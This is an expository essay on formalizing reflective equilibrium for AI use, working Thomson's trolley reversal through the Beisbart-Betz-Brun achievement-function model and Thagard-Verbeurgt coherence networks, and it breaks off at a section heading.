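# Making philosophical reasoning explicit enough for an AI to carry out

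## What it would mean to write down a philosophical method

Many philosophers describe their method as reflective equilibrium (RE). A philosopher starts from judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises the judgments or the principles until the two agree. The term refers to both this process and the agreement it ends in. The political philosopher John Rawls introduced the name in 1971, and the method is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. But philosophers seldom state the rules they use to make revisions, and a few began trying to state them fully enough for a computer only in the last decade.

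A disagreement about a runaway trolley shows the kind of question those rules would have to settle. The trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In 1985 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, but she reversed her answer in a 2008 paper called "Turning the Trolley".

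*Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer 2022) sets out the conflict behind this change of mind. Thomson began with four verdicts. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. The driver of a runaway trolley must steer it away from five people and toward one. A bystander at a switch may turn the trolley in the same way. A bystander on a footbridge must not push a large man onto the track to stop it. Thomson also had a principle that explained the verdicts about the judge and the footbridge: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. The principle doesn't apply to the driver, because he would be killing the five himself. But the bystander at the switch would only be letting the five die if he did nothing, and would be killing the one if he acted, so the principle implies that he must not turn the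 trolley. Thomson rejected the principle in 1985, but in 2008 she kept it and gave up her verdict about the bystander at the switch instead.

To work through this conflict, a machine would need the verdicts, the principle, and some indication of how firmly Thomson held each of them. It would also need rules for whether it could bring in new cases, what counts as a good enough reason to drop a verdict, and when to stop. A current language model would produce an answer without any of this, perhaps a good one. But it would fill in the missing rules from its training, and nobody would have written the method down.

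### Why AI safety has an interest

An AI that advises a government or runs a large part of an economy may face philosophical questions that its overseers cannot answer, such as how to weigh the interests of future people against those of the living, or whether a computer program can suffer. It could defer, which means leaving contested questions to human judgment and accepting human correction, or it could work out an answer by a method of its own.

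Deference keeps people in charge, but it gives the AI little guidance on questions that people cannot answer. Whether an AI should defer therefore depends partly on whether a better method is available. Anyone who wanted to design a method for the AI would need to know what good philosophical reasoning consists of, which is a question for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. RE is the obvious first candidate, since so many philosophers already say they use it.

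### Goodman, Rawls, and narrow and wide equilibrium

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium before it had that name. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, written in the 1950s, he asked what justifies a rule of logic. His answer was deliberately circular, because he held that rules are justified by agreeing with the inferences people accept, and that inferences are justified by agreeing with the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people amend the rule if they cannot accept its consequences, or give up the inference if they would rather keep the rule.

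In traditional logic, "all A are B" implies "some A are B". This rule allows the step from "all trespassers will face prosecution" to "some trespassers will face prosecution", which looks wrong if the warning has deterred everyone and there are no trespassers. Modern logicians brought the rules back into agreement with our judgments about such inferences by dropping this one. One could also do so by keeping the rule and reading "all trespassers" as presupposing that there is at least one.

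Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, applied the same back and forth to ethics. He replaced accepted inferences with considered judgments, which are the moral judgments people make when they are confident, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. His examples of firm judgments were that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. He thought people were much less sure how wealth should be distributed, and he hoped principles would offer guidance there. He looked for those principles using the original position, an imagined choice in which people pick rules for their society without knowing their own place in it. He expected to go back and forth, sometimes changing the description of that choice and sometimes withdrawing a judgment, and he treated even the firmest judgments as only provisionally fixed.

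Rawls distinguished two versions of this, now called narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person considers only principles that more or less match what she already thinks, and corrects the discrepancies. In the wide kind, she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her views may change radically. Rawls held that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop it after him, emphasized background theories, such as theories of what a person is or what role morality plays in a society. He required these theories to have some support beyond the moral judgments that support the principles, because otherwise they would add nothing to a narrow equilibrium.

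The difference is large in the trolley case. A narrow equilibrium would systematize Thomson's four verdicts. A wide one must also consider much else, including an argument by Peter Singer that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Singer holds that people recoil from the footbridge killing because their ancestors evolved among violence at close quarters, whereas killing with a trolley switch is too recent to have shaped anyone's emotions. He argues that this difference has no moral importance. A reasoner who accepted his argument might drop the footbridge verdict, which Thomson kept throughout, and adopt a principle of saving the greater number.

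### The four parts of an explicit procedure

An explicit procedure is a method stated so fully that a machine could follow it without further human judgment. Its writer must state its inputs, permitted steps, standard of success and stopping rule. In long division as taught in school, the inputs are two numbers, and the steps are to divide, multiply, subtract and bring down the next digit. The result is right if the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the original number. The pupil stops when there are no digits left to bring down.

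Rawls came closest to a full specification in defining the inputs to his method, twenty years before he named it. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) first defines competent judges as people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, watch for their own prejudices and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. It then defines which of their judgments count. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain by it. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, and a careful inquiry, including a hearing for everyone concerned, must come before the verdict. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must generally agree on similar cases. Finally, the judge must not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to test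 principles against these verdicts and the test would otherwise be circular.

The list is strict, although Rawls admitted that the tests for a competent judge were vague in borderline cases. It excludes hypothetical cases, and so all of Thomson's trolley verdicts. Even if hypothetical cases were allowed, the requirement of agreement might exclude the bystander verdict. Thomson thought most people shared it, but Ronzoni and Valentini observe that people often disagree about whether to divert the trolley.

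Later philosophers have mostly wanted to admit more judgments at the start. David Lewis counted intuitions as simply opinions and admitted them all. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise start from all of a reasoner's initial commitments, meaning the sentences about the topic that she accepts at the outset, and rely on the process itself to remove the bad ones. There is a good argument for this approach. If someone with far-right convictions also feels a faint, unsure attraction to equality, Rawls's confidence test would remove the judgments that might have corrected the rest. Still, a programmer has to choose which judgments to admit, and for a person like this the choice could decide the outcome.

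Besides judgments, a machine needs candidate theories, meaning sets of principles that systematize the commitments. For wide equilibrium, Rawls asked for all the plausible theories, but he doubted that "all" was well defined. In 1951 he had remarked that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for principles. Finding cases raises the same problem. Thomson changed her mind through a case she introduced in the 2008 paper, in which the bystander has a third option of turning the trolley onto himself. She judged that he must not sacrifice the workman to do a good deed when he could sacrifice himself instead. From this she argued that a bystander without the third option must not turn the trolley either, whether or not he would have been willing to die. Neither Goodman nor Rawls gives a rule that would lead a machine to that case.

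When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, Goodman and Rawls both let the reasoner decide which to revise. Goodman had a notion of weight, but as Baumberger and Brun explain it, weight is just the reasoner's resistance to changing something. On that account, Thomson's choices in 1985 and 2008 were both permitted, because she was less willing to give up the verdict the first time and the principle the second. The epistemologist Richard Foley complained in 1993 that reflective equilibrium amounts to advice to gather whatever data one thinks relevant and resolve the conflicts as one judges best.

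Rechnitzer tries to do better, using Baumberger and Brun's account of reflective equilibrium (RE). She alternates between two kinds of step. In one, the reasoner keeps her commitments fixed and changes the theory, either to fit them better or to make the theory simpler or otherwise more virtuous. In the other, the reasoner keeps the theory fixed and changes her commitments, while respecting her initial ones. These rules constrain the reasoner. At the start of Thomson's argument, dropping the bystander verdict would have removed the inconsistency at once, but Rechnitzer rules this out because nothing yet outweighed the verdict's own credibility. Dropping it becomes defensible only several steps later, when the theory also supports verdicts about willing and unwilling bystanders in nearly the same situation.

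Rechnitzer finds that there is often no clear criterion for how much fit with commitments to give up for a simpler theory, and that one can defend the trade-off only in retrospect, by whether the position as a whole became more plausible. The order of the steps can also matter. In the version of reflective equilibrium that the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends, the result may depend on which conflict the reasoner takes up first.

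Agreement between a theory and a reasoner's commitments is too easy to reach to serve as the standard of success. She can write down each of her verdicts as a separate principle, or adopt one very simple principle and reject every verdict that conflicts with it. In 1951 Rawls addressed the first problem by asking for as few principles as possible, though he conceded that simplicity is difficult to state precisely.

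For the second, Baumberger and Brun require that the reasoner be able to explain the changes to her original commitments in a way that makes it plausible she is still talking about the same subject. They argue that a theory that approved of hurting people for fun would not be a moral theory at all. They decline to set a percentage of commitments that may change. They also want the theory to serve the inquirer's goals, such as precision or breadth, and want some of the final commitments to be credible apart from how well they fit. They think how much each goal counts depends on the purpose of the inquiry. That seems right as a description of good philosophy, but a program would still need a specific weight for each goal.

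It is also uncertain what would count as success. Rawls compared moral theory with grammar, where the linguist looks for principles that reproduce a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. His wide equilibrium is therefore partly about psychology, because it concerns what a given person would come to accept. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* shows that Daniels deliberately left the psychology out. A machine working for Thomson would have to be told whether its goal is to model her or to find the most defensible view about trolleys.

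Goodman's account gives no stopping point other than agreement. For Rawls, agreement is always provisional, because a new case or argument can upset it. He accepted that nobody could finish the wide version, and he compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals from the tradition. He asked whether an ideal equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can achieve it, but set these questions aside as beyond reach.

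Rechnitzer's rule is to stop when neither kind of step would improve the position. She distinguishes this from success. At the end of Thomson's argument, she sees no obvious improvement left to make, and the theory and the commitments agree. But nobody had tied the position to background theories or compared it with rivals, so by her criteria it was not yet in equilibrium. A machine would need both the stopping rule and the criteria for equilibrium, and an instruction for what to report when a position meets only the stopping rule.

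Some of the method's defenders would rather leave these gaps unfilled. T. M. Scanlon argues that RE should let every kind of judgment and principle compete, and should not single out any class of them in advance as justified. This is a serious objection to writing the procedure down, because whoever fixes the filter and the weights has already taken a philosophical position, which the machine will then apply. But leaving them unfixed has caused problems in the debate about RE itself. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, observe that many disputes over the method have remained inconclusive because descriptions of it were so vague, and warn that a defender can quietly adjust the definition to meet each objection. The same three philosophers published a formal model of RE in 2021, one of a few that have appeared since 2017.

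## The Beisbart, Betz and Brun model of reflective equilibrium

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replace the philosopher's sense of fit with a score for every combination of commitments and theory. The reasoner changes her theory and her commitments in turn, each time choosing the option with the highest score, and stops when neither kind of change would raise it. They wanted to show that the method can be stated fully without contradiction, which some critics had doubted, and to give both sides of the debate about reflective equilibrium something definite to test.

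### Sentences, arguments and theories

Someone first has to write down a sentence pool, a fixed list of the sentences relevant to the topic. The pool includes the negation of every sentence in it, so the reasoner can accept a sentence, reject it by accepting its negation, or take no view. The model treats each sentence as a single unit. In *Virtuously Circular*, a doctoral dissertation on the model, Freivogel (2023) acknowledges that such a framework cannot represent the inner structure of sentences or reasoning from probabilities.

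Freivogel has also condensed Thomson's trolley problem into four sentences, using Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's argument. Three are Thomson's verdicts that the judge must not have the innocent person executed (Judge), that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley (Switch), and that the bystander on the footbridge must not push the large man (Footbridge). The fourth is her principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone (Let Die).

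The pool comes with a list of valid arguments that connect its sentences. There are three here: Let Die implies Judge, it implies Footbridge, and it implies the negation of Switch. Anyone who rejects a conclusion must also reject its premise, so accepting Switch means rejecting Let Die. Beisbart, Betz and Brun call the sentences and arguments together a dialectical structure, which stays the same throughout the process.

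The reasoner's commitments can be any set of sentences from the pool that does not contain both a sentence and its negation. They can still conflict in less obvious ways. For example, she could accept both Let Die and Switch and resolve the conflict in later revisions. In Freivogel's example, she starts with Judge, Switch and Footbridge.

A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, and any sentence can serve as a principle. But a theory must be consistent, meaning that someone could extend it to a view on every sentence in the pool without violating any of the arguments. The theory's content is the set of sentences that all such extensions share. If the theory is Let Die alone, its content is Let Die, Judge, Footbridge and the negation of Switch.

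### The achievement function

The score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the current commitments. Faithfulness measures how many of the initial commitments the reasoner has kept. Systematicity is higher for theories that imply a lot from few principles.

The model measures account and faithfulness by adding up penalties. For account, it compares the commitments with the theory's content across the pool. For faithfulness, it compares the initial commitments with the current ones.

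| Result for each sentence | Penalty for account | Penalty for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets contradict each other | 1 | 1 |
| A commitment that the theory does not imply, or an initial commitment that the reasoner has dropped | 1 | 1 |
| An implication of the theory that the reasoner does not accept, or a commitment that she has added | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both sets take the same view, or neither takes one | 0 | 0 |

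Let *N* be the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. Let *a* and *f* be the total penalties for account and faithfulness. Let *p* be the number of principles in the theory and *c* the number of sentences in its content. Then:

- Account: A = 1 − (a / N)²
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (f / N)²
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)², or 0 if the theory is empty

Because of the squares, a small mismatch lowers the score only slightly, and each further mismatch lowers it more than the one before. Under the systematicity formula, a theory with a single principle always scores 1, even if the principle implies nothing except itself. Beisbart and colleagues meant theories with more content to count as more systematic, but content affects the score only when a theory has two or more principles.

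The achievement function, Z, is the weighted sum of the three measures:

Z = αA · A + αS · S + αF · F

The weights αA, αS and αF cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A global optimum is a combination of commitments and theory that no other combination outscores, given the same initial commitments.

A global optimum may still leave some mismatch between theory and commitments, because greater simplicity can outweigh a worse fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun therefore define a full RE state as a global optimum in which the theory's content is exactly the set of commitments. In their weaker RE state, the theory and the commitments only have to be consistent with each other.

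### The two rules of revision

The reasoner starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, and then alternates between two steps:

1. **Revision of theory.** She holds her commitments fixed, compares all consistent theories, and adopts the one that gives the highest Z.
2. **Revision of commitments.** She holds her theory fixed, compares all sets of commitments that do not contain both a sentence and its negation, and adopts the one that gives the highest Z.

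If several options tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops when she reaches a fixed point, where a full round changes neither her theory nor her commitments.

The process always reaches one. The reasoner never moves to a lower score, since she can always stay where she is, and when scores tie she keeps what she has. So every change raises Z, and she can never return to a combination she has left. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations, so she must eventually run out of improvements.

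### The trolley case worked by hand

Freivogel uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The first step is to find the best theory for the commitments Judge, Switch and Footbridge.

Suppose the reasoner tries Let Die. It contradicts her on Switch, for a penalty of 1, and she has no view yet on Let Die itself, for a penalty of 0.3. The total is 1.3 and the pool has four sentences, so account is 1 − (1.3 / 4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has not changed any commitments. Therefore:

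Z = 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.942

She could instead use her three verdicts as principles. They fit her commitments almost perfectly, with an account of 0.994, which falls short of 1 because they imply the negation of Let Die, on which she has no view. But three principles with a content of four sentences have a systematicity of only 1 − (2 / 4)², or 0.75, and Z is 0.909. No theory has a higher Z than Let Die, so she adopts it.

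Now she holds Let Die fixed as her theory and reconsiders her commitments. The main options are:

| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Switch, Footbridge | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Judge, Switch, Footbridge, Let Die | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Judge, Footbridge, Let Die, with no view on Switch | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Judge, Footbridge, Let Die, negation of Switch | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

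She reverses her verdict on the bystander at the switch, which raises the score from 0.942 to 0.994. Another round changes nothing. The theory implies all her commitments and nothing else, and no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher, so this is a full RE state.

Thomson also reached this conclusion in 2008, but through her case with a third option, which is not in the pool. Here the principle does best because it covers two of the three verdicts very simply, and because giving up the third matters little when faithfulness has a weight of only 0.10.

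The result also depends on the weights. Once the reasoner has adopted Let Die, keeping Switch lowers account by one sixteenth and reversing it lowers faithfulness by one sixteenth, so she reverses it if account has more weight and keeps it if faithfulness does. The 2021 paper uses 0.35 for account and 0.55 for systematicity, and Freivogel has these two values the other way round. Both use 0.10 for faithfulness, and the trolley example has the same result with either set of weights.

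The result is different with weights of 0.65 for account, 0.25 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The list of three verdicts now scores 0.934 as a first theory, just ahead of Let Die at 0.931. The reasoner adopts the list, adds the negation of Let Die to her commitments, and stops with a score of 0.938. Her final position is close to Thomson's in 1985.

Her theory and commitments match exactly, but she is not in a full RE state. The 2008 position would score 0.994 with the same weights. To reach it, she would have to change her theory and commitments together, but the rules let her change only one at a time, and either change alone would lower her score.

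### Seven sentences and two equally good answers

The examples in the 2021 paper use seven sentences without content, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, and s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. So s1 and s2 are inconsistent with each other, which makes them rival principles. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

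In three of the four examples, s1 is the single best theory. A reasoner who starts with s3, s4 and s5 adopts s1 and accepts everything it implies. If she starts with s2 as well, her commitments are inconsistent, because s2 implies the negation of s4. She gives up s2, since s1 accounts for her three other commitments. If she starts with s3, s4, s5, s7 and the negation of s6, she gives up s7, which s1 does not imply.

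The remaining example, case C, starts with the commitments s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. They are consistent, and none implies another. The principle s1 covers s3, s4 and s5 but conflicts with s6, while the principle s2 covers s5, s6 and s7 but conflicts with s4. The situation is symmetrical, so the rules give no reason to prefer either principle. One run of the process follows, with scores calculated from the formulas above.

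| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes s2 and s3 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | The reasoner accepts all that the theory implies, rejecting s1 and s4 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | She removes s3 from the theory | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops s3 from her commitments | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| 5 | No change of theory | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
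| 6 | No change of commitments | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

At step 1 the theory consisting of s1 and s7 would have scored equally well, and the program chose between the two at random.

The reasoner includes s3 in her theory at step 1 but removes it at step 3 because the squares in the formulas make leaving it out lower account more when the fit is poor. Leaving s3 out improves systematicity by about 0.020 at either step. At step 1, when the fit is still poor, it would lower account by 0.086. By step 3 the fit is perfect, and it lowers account by only 0.020. Since systematicity has the larger weight, the gain now outweighs the loss.

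With Freivogel's weights, the reasoner would keep s3, because account then counts for more than systematicity. She would make no changes after step 2, and her score would be 0.991, although the state reached at step 4 would score 0.992 with those weights too. The two published sets of weights give the same result in the trolley case but lead to different fixed points here.

Step 4 is also a close call. Dropping s3 raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so it is worthwhile only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness, and the 2021 paper gives it three and a half times the weight. Nothing the reasoner accepts by then counts against s3, and she gives it up only because her principle does not imply it. This result is questionable in ethics, where a person may have good reason to keep a conviction that her theory does not explain.

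If the random choice at step 1 had gone the other way, the reasoner would have ended with s1 as her principle, rejected s6 and dropped s7. Both end states score 0.992 and are full RE states, but they disagree about s1, s2, s4 and s6. This is a very simple case of underdetermination, since the same starting point and rules permit two answers. Beisbart and colleagues raise the possibility of following every branch when there is a tie, which would at least show the user all the answers. Much larger simulations have since measured how often ties lead to different results.

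### How often the process finds the best state

To see whether their examples were typical, Beisbart, Betz and Brun ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they kept the seven sentences, the arguments and the weights, and chose the initial commitments at random. 95% of the fixed points were global optima, and 75% of those were full RE states. In the second, they used the initial commitments from the four examples and varied the weights at random. 88% of the fixed points were global optima, and 65% of those were full RE states.

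The percentages for full RE states apply only to the runs that reached a global optimum. Of all runs, about 71% ended in a full RE state when the starting points varied, and about 57% did when the weights varied.

A run can miss the global optimum because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments, as in the trolley example with a heavy weight on account. Even a global optimum may not be a full RE state, because the gain from a simpler theory sometimes outweighs an imperfect fit with the commitments.

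DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a project page from the Karlsruhe side, concludes that the process is likely to reach a full RE state and that this justifies the method as a means to an end. That conclusion is fair for random starting points but generous for random weights, where more than two in five runs fell short of a full RE state. All 1,000 runs also used the same seven sentences and the same arguments, so they are weak evidence of how the process would perform on a real philosophical topic.

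Beisbart, Betz and Brun also proved that for every global optimum there is some starting point from which the process can reach it. Their proof starts the reasoner with the commitments that belong to the optimum, so she only has to find the theory. It does not show that a reasoner who starts with different commitments would reach the same optimum.

### Choosing the weights

The scores in these examples depend on numbers that somebody chose. Freivogel examines several ways to avoid choosing numbers by ranking theories on each virtue separately and then combining the rankings, and finds that none of them allows a real trade-off.

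One way is to rank the virtues themselves in order of priority. If fit comes first, the reasoner considers simplicity only when two theories fit equally well, so no gain in simplicity can make up for even a tiny loss of fit. Another is to prefer the simpler theory when other things are equal, which they rarely are. A third is to discard any theory that some rival beats on one virtue and at least matches on all the others, but this can leave many theories to choose from. Repeating the comparison on smaller groups of virtues produces a fuller ranking, but still gives no way to weigh a large gain on one virtue against a small loss on another.

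A more general obstacle also comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He had voters in mind, but the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the result to theoretical virtues in 2011. Freivogel takes these difficulties as a reason to use numerical measures, which record how much better one theory is than another. Such measures make it possible to trade one virtue off against another, but someone has to choose how much weight each virtue gets.

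At one extreme, account has all the weight, and a reasoner with consistent commitments adopts them as her theory and accepts whatever follows from them. At the other, account has no weight, and she can keep all her initial commitments alongside a simple theory that contradicts them. In both cases every fixed point is provably a global optimum, so reaching a global optimum does not by itself make the result good philosophy.

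Beisbart and colleagues describe three ways to choose weights between these extremes. Philosophers could look for the weights that best reproduce what defenders of RE expect of it, and treat those weights as part of the method. They could let the weights depend on the topic. Or they could leave the choice to each reasoner, which would let the model describe many actual changes of mind, including both of Thomson's positions. But as Beisbart and colleagues admit, the method would then give little specific advice and might seem arbitrary.

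Freivogel chose his weights by searching many combinations for ones with which the process often reaches full RE states. This suits his purpose of comparing the results of successful runs, but it is no reason to think that fit matters more than simplicity in ethics. Some familiar disputes also depend on the weights. For example, critics have long called RE too conservative, and in the model a reasoner becomes more conservative as the weight of faithfulness increases.

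A user need not know the right weights exactly. Beisbart, Betz and Brun proved that if several sets of weights produce the same global optima, every mixture of those sets does too. A user can therefore test a few widely separated sets and, if the results match, expect the same result from everything in between. They report that their own weights lie in a larger region that gives identical results for their examples. Where different weights give different results, as they do for case C, the user has to make a philosophical choice before the program can run.

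### Choosing the sentences and arguments

The reasoner can adopt only principles that someone has put in the pool. If nobody had written down Let Die, she could not have discovered it. The program cannot invent cases either, so it could never find the case that changed Thomson's mind.

The choice of sentences in the pool can also determine the answer in advance. Suppose someone adds a fifth sentence to the trolley example, "Judge, Switch and Footbridge are all true." This sentence is a one-principle theory that implies all three verdicts. With Freivogel's weights, adding it changes the reasoner's answer from the 2008 one to the 1985 one. The reasoner adopts the new theory at once, rejects Let Die, keeps every initial commitment and ends with a perfect score of 1.

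Beisbart, Betz and Brun anticipate this sort of trick. They note that a pool need not contain the sentence that joins several principles into one, and they suggest leaving out complicated principles. That solves the problem in an obvious case like this one, but in general someone has to decide which principles are too complicated, and simplicity was one of the things the formulas were meant to measure.

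The arguments contain philosophical judgments too. In the trolley example, Let Die implies the negation of Switch only because whoever wrote the arguments decided that a bystander who turns the trolley kills the workman, and that one who does nothing merely lets the five die. Some philosophers would dispute this, but the program cannot. An AI could draft the sentences and arguments instead of a person, but it would still need a method for choosing them, which the model does not provide.

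Other simplifications are easier to remove. For example, the model gives every initial commitment the same importance, so it cannot represent someone who is certain about the footbridge and hesitant about the switch. Beisbart, Betz and Brun say that a weight for each commitment would be easy to add, and that they left weights out to limit the number of adjustable values. Adding them would bring the model closer to Goodman's notion of weight, but would require a number for each commitment.

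The model represents narrow RE, because it contains only commitments and one theory. Beisbart, Betz and Brun suggest two ways to add the background theories that wide RE requires. One is to count an argument as valid if it is valid given the background theories. The other is to put a background theory in the pool and forbid the reasoner to contradict it. Both would work formally, but they protect the background theory from revision. If Singer's argument about the evolution of our reactions to the footbridge case were part of the background, for example, it could constrain the reasoner's ethics, but she could never doubt it on ethical grounds.

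The model also counts a principle as accounting for a commitment only if the principle strictly implies the commitment, although principles sometimes support a judgment without proving it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun propose treating some of the arguments as inductive, which would turn consistency into a looser kind of coherence. They leave the details to later work.

### The number of positions to search

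At each step, the reasoner compares every available theory or every available set of commitments. She can accept, reject or take no view on each sentence, so a pool of *n* sentences allows 3ⁿ positions. Four sentences allow 81 and seven allow 2,187. To find the global optimum, a computer has to consider pairs made up of a set of commitments and a theory. Seven sentences could give nearly 4.8 million pairs, which a computer can still handle easily.

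Real topics are much larger. Freivogel estimates that Rechnitzer's application of RE to a precautionary principle, a rule about when to guard against uncertain dangers, involves well over a hundred elements. A hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions. A computer checking a trillion positions per second would need more than 10²⁸ years to get through them all.

One objection to the model's rules of revision is that nobody reasons like this, and that Goodman described a process of small adjustments. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the objection concerns only the rules. The achievement function and the definition of a full RE state do not depend on how the reasoner searches, so one could keep both and use different rules, such as changing at most one commitment at a time. They regard their rules as a means of reaching good states, and expect that other rules may sometimes work better.

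The reply shows that the difficulty does not make the model incoherent, but not that anyone could use the model as it stands on a large topic. Freivogel notes that a program that searched only nearby positions could handle many more sentences but could no longer determine the global optimum. Its user would know that the program had reached a fixed point, but would have no general way to check whether that point was a full RE state.

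## Coherence and probability as alternative formal accounts

The achievement function combines fit, simplicity and closeness to the starting point in one score. Two other accounts each make a different part of reflective equilibrium precise. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt define how coherent a set of views is, and they treat principles and verdicts alike. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses probabilities to define the state in which reflection should end, but does not say how to reach it.

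### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) starts from a list of elements, which in ethics are principles and particular judgments. Weighted constraints join pairs of elements. A constraint is positive if the two elements fit together, for example because one implies or explains the other, and negative if they conflict.

The reasoner must accept or reject every element. She satisfies a positive constraint between two elements by accepting both or rejecting both, and a negative constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The coherence of her position is the total weight of the constraints she satisfies, and she looks for the position with the highest total.

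In the example of the four trolley sentences, a positive constraint of weight 1 joins Let Die to each of the verdicts it implies, Judge and Footbridge. A negative constraint joins Let Die to Switch, with a weight of 3 because a contradiction is serious. If the reasoner accepts Let Die, Judge and Footbridge and rejects Switch, she satisfies all three constraints and scores 5. She also scores 5 if she accepts Switch and rejects the other three. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements never changes which constraints are satisfied, so the constraints alone cannot distinguish a sensible position from its opposite.

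Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this by favoring some elements. In their models of science, the favored elements are the results of observations and experiments. The program links each one to a special unit that always stays accepted, which makes a result harder to reject but not impossible. In ethics, a reasoner could favor her initial judgments in the same way. Let *w* be the weight of the link from the special unit to each of Judge, Switch and Footbridge. The main options are then:

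| Accepted sentences | Coherence | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Die, Judge, Footbridge (Thomson in 2008) | 5 + 2*w* | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Judge, Switch, Footbridge (Thomson in 1985) | 3 + 3*w* | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| All four | 2 + 3*w* | 2 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Switch only | 5 + *w* | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The 2008 position wins when *w* is between 0 and 2, and the 1985 position wins when *w* is above 2. So *w* plays much the same role as the weight of faithfulness in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, and somebody has to choose its value.

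The most coherent position can also be inconsistent. If the negative constraint had a weight of 1 instead of 3, and *w* were 1.5, the most coherent position would be to accept all four sentences, although Let Die and Switch contradict each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt want the reasoner to satisfy the constraints as far as possible, but they grant that a theory of truth may need a stricter rule for contradictions.

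They also acknowledge that their constraints join only two elements at a time. Let Die conflicts with Switch only on the assumption that turning the trolley kills the workman. If that assumption becomes a separate element, any two of the three sentences can be true together, but all three cannot. Constraints between pairs cannot express this three-way conflict, but arguments in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model can, because they may have any number of premises.

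### Searching for the most coherent position

Checking every position is impractical here, as it is in the Beisbart, Betz and Brun model, because a hundred elements allow 2¹⁰⁰ positions, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that solving coherence problems is at least as hard as MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. MAX CUT is the same as a coherence problem in which every constraint is negative. A fast method that solved every coherence problem exactly would therefore also solve MAX CUT, along with a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, so there is probably no such method for coherence either.

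A program can still look for a good position without checking them all. The simplest method takes the elements one at a time and accepts or rejects each, depending on which choice satisfies more weight so far, but the result can depend on the order. With *w* at 1.5, a reasoner who considers Switch first accepts it, then rejects Let Die, and reaches the 1985 position with a score of 7.5. If she considers Judge and Footbridge first, then Let Die and finally Switch, she reaches the 2008 position with a score of 8.

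Another method starts from a random position and repeatedly changes whichever single element raises the score most. It can also get stuck. Changing any one element of the 1985 position lowers the score, so a program that reached that position would stay there.

Thagard mostly uses a neural network. Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1, and all the units start at a small value such as 0.01. A positive constraint links two units so that they raise each other's activation, and a negative constraint links them so that an active unit suppresses the other. The program repeatedly updates all the units at once until their activations stop changing. It then accepts the elements whose activation is above zero.

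Nobody has proved that such a network will always settle, or that it will settle on the best position. In practice, networks with more than 400 units and 10,000 links settled in fewer than 200 rounds. Thagard and Verbeurgt also adapted a method for MAX CUT that is guaranteed to find, on average, a position with at least 87.8% of the highest possible coherence. When they compared it with the neural network on existing models of scientific and practical reasoning, the results matched except where positions tied.

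That is good evidence that the network works well on such problems. The guarantee is less useful in philosophy than it might be in engineering, because a position almost as coherent as the best one can give the opposite answer. With *w* at 1.5, the 1985 position has 94% of the coherence of the 2008 position, but the two differ on whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

### Principles and judgments in one network

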